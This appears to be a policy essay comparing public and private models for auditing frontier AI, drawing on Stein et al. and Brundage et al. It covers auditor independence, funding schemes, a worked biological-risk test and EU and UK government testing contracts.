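*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looked for a general rule in nine existing systems for auditing risky industries. Eight are American and cover civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, credit ratings, and cyber security at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's system for large online platforms. The paper uses "audit" broadly, to include the kind of exploratory testing AISI does.

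An audit can be split into three jobs: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. For an AI model, this means writing the tasks, running the model on them and deciding what the results mean. Each job can be done by a different organisation. US officials take a large part in all three when they certify an airliner. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials mainly check the auditors.

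To explain such differences, Stein and colleagues scored each industry as low, medium or high on seven factors:

| Factor | How they measured it | Civil aircraft | Radio devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | Britain's National Risk Register | Medium | Low |
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of technical standards, and how many are unfinished | Medium | Low |
| Cost of checking claims | How invasive the tests are | High | Medium |
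| Sensitivity of information | Government rules on who may see it | High | High |
| Market concentration | Companies' market shares | High | Low |
| Rarity of skills | Salaries | Medium | Low |
| Public attention | Google News results | Medium | Low |

One paper combines harm, uncertainty, checking costs and sensitivity into a concept called "criticality". Public bodies did more of the auditing in industries that had high criticality and were dominated by a few companies. For example, officials can inspect a handful of aircraft makers but could not test every new radio device.

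They measured market concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. For AI they assumed six developers, two with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5%. That gives 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875, well above the 1,000 they treat as high.

They drew a three-step procedure from these cases. First, a policymaker asks how critical an audit is. If it is highly critical, a public body or independent experts it appoints should do it. Second, the policymaker asks who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. This question matters most when criticality is low or there are many audits to do. Third, the policymaker picks the type of auditor that fits both answers.

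They apply the procedure to AI and recommend that public bodies take a direct part in testing models for critical risks, especially when the test needs sensitive information or deep access to the model. They suggest mixed teams of officials, appointed experts and senior people from the developer, with security clearances for auditors who get deep access to highly capable models. Private firms could do most of the rest under public oversight, including checks on how a company manages risk (governance audits), checks on how well it protects its models from theft (security audits), and simple model tests that need only ordinary queries.

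An appointed expert can work for a private firm, so this plan does not require civil servants to run even the most dangerous tests. It mainly rules out firms that the developer has chosen and paid.

Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of the nine systems worked. They assumed that a system works well when its auditors suit its risks, and their cases show only what governments chose to do. Aviation is a good reason for caution, because it was one of the systems with the most public involvement and still delegated too much to the company it was supposed to check. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) cite them in *Frontier AI Auditing* as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify its own work.

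The scores also give limited support to the argument that secrecy requires a government tester. Aircraft and radio devices both score high for sensitive information because export controls cover both, yet private auditors do most of the work on radio devices. Secrecy probably matters more when the potential harm is also severe and checks are expensive.

The scores also leave it unclear how critical AI is. If low counts as 1 and high as 3, radio devices average 1.43 across all the factors, aircraft 2.43 and nuclear cyber security 2.66. AI could average from 1.7 to 2.86, which covers most of the range between the least and most critical industries. Part of the uncertainty was about secrecy, because few rules restricted information about AI models in 2024. The US government has since classified its benchmark for cyber abilities, which would raise the secrecy score.

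If AI turns out to be highly critical, Stein and colleagues think a public body in a large jurisdiction such as the US would need hundreds of auditors. They scaled other regulators' staff numbers to the revenue of the American AI industry, then about $25 billion. This gives 100 to 200 people based on medical device regulation, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cyber security. They call these rough approximations, and revenue is a poor guide to the number of tests because a developer can double its sales without releasing more models.

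### The case for mostly private auditors

In a plan published in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues propose that private organisations, both commercial and non-profit, do most of the auditing while governments set the rules and punish bad auditors. Several co-authors work for private testers, including METR and Apollo Research, which could expect more work under this plan.

They doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists, adapt to new kinds of model, or match the pace of private companies. Their figures do not fit this doubt very well. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20, compared with more than 100 technical staff at AISI. They also credit AISI and CAISI with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. CAISI's small budget and AISI's recent loss of senior people are better evidence for their view.

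Their other argument, that no single institution should have too much power over AI, has become more persuasive since they wrote it. Under the June 2026 order, the NSA's director decides which models count as covered, using a secret threshold. If governments also did nearly all the testing, few outsiders would know enough to challenge a mistaken or politically motivated verdict.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a good result for one model can mislead. A developer may have a riskier version that only its staff use, or may relax a filter the week after the test. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window may also behave differently inside an agent that has tools and works for hours. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

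| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the audit should catch | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Obvious faults | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | More of the model's workings, safety records, and staff in several departments | Carelessness, and gaps between policy and practice | $1 million or more |
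| 3. High | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Everything at level 3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception by a determined developer | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors take much of what the developer tells them on trust. At level 2, they repeat some of the developer's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January they thought level 3 was very difficult and level 4 was not yet feasible, but that both might be possible in 2027 with enough investment.

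METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic drew on internal records, as a level 2 audit would, but it was much narrower because it covered only the pace of the company's research.

The levels mostly measure how far an auditor can avoid relying on the developer's word, not how well the auditor understands attackers. An auditor at level 3 could confirm every statement a developer made about its biology tests and still miss the step at which real plots fail. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to need security clearances and national-security information mainly at level 4, but a weapons test may need secret knowledge even if it lasts only three weeks.

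They also think a purely private system would fail and produce "compliance theater". Auditors who compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient, and a developer could shop around for an easy one. Business customers might avoid models without a good audit, but some developers hardly sell to businesses. Governments would therefore have to set minimum standards for auditors' skills and independence, and act against negligent auditors.

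Their preferred supervisor is a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the Enron accounting scandal. The body would write standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. A government would approve the standards, but the body could pay its staff more than the civil service does. Britain has some experience of this kind of supervision, because the NCSC already approves private penetration testers through its CHECK scheme.

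### Who has an interest in the result

A tester with excellent staff and full access is of little use if it has a reason to bias its findings. A tester therefore has to build and protect its independence as it would any other capability, such as a secure office or a team of virologists.

The usual worry is that a testing firm depends on the developer's money. In other industries, auditors often have to be careful once a single client provides 10% or 15% of their annual fees. If five developers equally fund a testing firm with an income of £8 million, each provides 20%. To cut each share to 15%, the firm would have to earn another £2.7 million from other customers, and to cut it to 10%, another £8 million. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit because there are so few developers.

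They propose several other protections. An auditor's fee should never depend on the result, and the lead auditor should own no shares in the company being audited. Former employees of a developer should wait before auditing it, although they could do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. Standard contract terms and public disclosure of financial ties would make it harder for a developer to pick a lenient auditor. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founders include METR, SecureBio and RAND, has published a first standard, AEF-1, that requires testers to disclose possible conflicts of interest.

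A bigger change would be to stop developers paying their auditors directly. An industry levy could fund the work, or a regulator could collect the money and assign the auditors. There is some evidence that this helps from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues gave some factories a randomly chosen auditor who was paid from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. A pollution reading is much easier to recheck than a judgement about biological weapons, so the benefit might be smaller in AI.

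Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they would also be a good source of money for tests of ordinary failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. They have less reason to pay for tests of catastrophic misuse, because a policy limits how much the insurer can lose, and some insurers are already trying to exclude AI harm from their policies altogether.

None of these payment schemes would protect a tester from losing access to the developer's next model. To be sure of keeping access, the tester would need a legal right to it, such as the one the EU can give its appointed experts.

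Governments have conflicts of interest too. A government that buys a model for its ministries or armed forces would be embarrassed by a report that the model is unsafe. Some also promote the industry. DSIT, which runs AISI, is responsible for growing the British AI sector, and CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose job includes helping American companies sell abroad. A damning CAISI report on a Chinese model therefore serves a commercial purpose as well as a security one. These conflicts are a reason to want someone else to check a government's findings, though they don't mean the findings are wrong.

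A government can also be a developer's opponent. In 2026 the US government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and used export controls to restrict its models. If an official test had then found a serious weakness in Claude, Anthropic could reasonably have wondered whether another company's model would have got the same verdict.

Stein and colleagues rated public bodies highly for independence because the public can scrutinise them. That is often true of an aviation regulator but much less true of an intelligence agency with a classified benchmark. Their plan therefore relies on public scrutiny that national-security testing tends to remove.

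The remedies for governments are less developed. Brundage and colleagues want several governments to be able to appoint and remove board members of the body that supervises auditors, so that no single government controls that body. A country could also move its testers out of the department that promotes or buys AI, and give them a legal right, which AISI lacks, to publish findings that contain no secrets. A second government could repeat important tests, although two allies might share the same political interests.

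### One biological test under both plans

Suppose a developer intends to release a model in four weeks. It wants to know whether the model would help someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology to make a dangerous virus. Neither group of researchers works through such a case, but their general rules imply roughly this division:

| Job | Stein and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
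| Write the threat model | AISI, with outside biologists and help from the developer | A lead private auditor and a biosecurity specialist |
| Build the proxy tasks | Private specialists working with AISI | The biosecurity specialist |
| Run simple question sets | A private firm | The private auditor |
| Test the model without safeguards | AISI, or cleared experts it appoints | The private auditor |
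| Check the tasks against secret knowledge | AISI and government laboratories | Nobody, unless a government agrees to help |
| Judge the results and report | AISI | The private auditor |

Under Stein and colleagues' plan, AISI could check its threat model against intelligence on real plots. The private auditor in the other plan would rely on published cases, its specialists, and whatever the developer chose to share.

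The proxy tasks would probably look much the same under either plan, because the same few organisations would write them. One task might be to explain how to rescue a failed attempt to grow a harmless virus. Brundage and colleagues want the developer to promise not to keep the tasks or train on them. The auditor could also add distinctive text to the files, so it could later check whether a model had been trained on them.

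Some methods take much more work to run than others. Stein and colleagues collected estimates from eleven specialists in 2024. Simple benchmarks needed one to three people for a week. For expert red teaming on weapons risks, they forecast that within one to three years thorough testing might take 10 to 100 people for a month if the risks proved serious. A test needing 100 people would occupy nearly all of AISI's technical staff until the model's release.

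A private auditor might struggle to pay for so many people. If a specialist costs £200,000 a year, the $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit would pay for about 13 to 27 specialists for a month, with nothing left for computing. That is enough for a modest biology test but not for the larger ones the specialists had in mind. A full audit would also have to cover cyber attacks and other risks.

The plans differ most in the check against secret knowledge. Government scientists could drop a misleading proxy task without telling the firm why, whereas a private auditor working alone might not know the task was misleading.

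Each plan has a different weakness in reporting. AISI could give the developer a well-informed verdict, but secrecy might prevent it from giving the reasons, and the public might hear nothing. The private auditor would give its full report to the developer's board and publish a summary. Brundage and colleagues want such reports to list what the auditor did not examine, so readers should learn that nobody had checked the tasks against classified information, but not whether the omission mattered.

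Combining the plans would avoid some of these problems. Officials could approve the threat model and the proxy tasks in advance, and an accredited firm could run the tasks. The government would need its own experts in the weeks before release only if the scores were alarming or hard to interpret. Officials and the firm might still disagree. The firm might find only a small uplift and want to report a low risk, when officials know that a small uplift at that step is enough to be dangerous. The contract would have to specify who makes the final judgement and whether the firm may publish its own.

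Someone must also be able to act on the test results. Stein and colleagues suggest linking audit results to regulatory enforcement and having developers commit to specific responses before each test. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, go further and propose a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause the development of a model, which no institute has the power to do today.

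### What governments already buy

The EU has outsourced more of the testing process than the plan by Stein and colleagues might suggest. The European Commission sought contractors for six packages of work in a 2025 tender notice titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*, after the law it supports. Five packages cover particular risks: weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and wider effects on society. The sixth covers software and cloud support for testing AI agents. The whole tender was worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

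Contractors on the five risk packages help write threat models and set thresholds. They also build tests that only the Commission can use, adapt public ones, and brief officials on new models and incidents. The Commission can also order red teaming and uplift studies.

A consortium led by the American non-profit FAR.AI won the three-year contract for the package on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The other members are SecureBio and the risk-modelling group SaferAI. GovAI, a research organisation, will help with threat models as a subcontractor. Nemesys Insights will contribute its knowledge of weapons, and EquiStamp will do engineering.

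SecureBio (2026) is bringing its existing Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's system. It will also write new biological tests to fill gaps, and will measure how human experts perform so that officials can compare a model's score with theirs. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, is working on the package about effects on society (*AI safety project work*, 2026).

The Commission has no weapons laboratories of its own, which may be why it bought threat models as well as tasks. None of the contractors' announcements mentions classified information. The contract is good evidence that a public body can get a serious weapons-testing programme from private specialists, but we can't tell from it how much the programme will miss without classified information.

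The budget is small for the job. If the Commission had divided the money equally, each package would get about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year. The six organisations on the weapons package would then share roughly the price of one level 1 audit each year.

AISI has bought narrower pieces of work. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* advertised a £950,000 contract for tests in chemistry and biology. The supplier writes questions and marking rubrics, provides expert scores for comparison, has experts grade answers, and supports studies of human uplift. AISI gives detailed guidance for each piece of work, and the department specified that all its biological research would use peaceful applications of biology. So AISI pays outsiders to build proxy tests and help mark them, but controls their purpose.

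Earlier purchases were smaller and faster. DSIT (2024) paid FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, £235,084 under an eight-week contract for biology tests in which the model could use software tools. Another contract, which the AI Safety Institute (2024) awarded for cyber tests and advice on safeguards, grew by half to £293,151 before it ended that April. The department awarded both contracts directly, without a competition.

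The largest of these contracts, worth £5 million, went to Rethink Priorities UK, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. Rethink Priorities helps AISI research and test models' ability to hack and to act autonomously, and DSIT wants the results to inform decisions about security risks and how to reduce them. So AISI uses outside help even in cyber security, where it has published some of its best work.

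It has also bought some threat modelling. Under DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024), the London firm Faculty received £298,630 to improve AISI's account of how people attack AI models' safeguards. Much of that knowledge is public because researchers and hobbyists openly share their methods. RAND Europe received £348,959 under DSIT's *CNI Monitoring* to develop ways of tracking AI risks in critical national infrastructure. DSIT (2025) also recorded a £2.3 million contract with the company Smarter Society to run a fund for outside evaluations.

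These seven British contracts add up to about £9.4 million over several years, or a seventh of AISI's budget for one year. AISI may have other contracts, but judging by these, it contracts out a modest share of its work.

Public contracts could make private testers less dependent on developers, but a small organisation has to know how to win them. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, written by someone who works in EU procurement support, complained that AI safety groups were not applying for such tenders. Several evidently applied in the end.

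Governments and developers now share some suppliers. Nemesys Insights, which will advise the Commission on weapons risks, worked with Amazon on its large study of weapons planning. If the Commission ever investigated an Amazon model, it would have to consider whether Nemesys was independent enough to take part.

Two tests can also be less independent than they look if they share a supplier. SecureBio won a contract from CAISI before it won the European one. If both governments used its virology questions and those questions missed an important laboratory skill, American and European officials could reach the same wrong conclusion and be reassured that they agreed.
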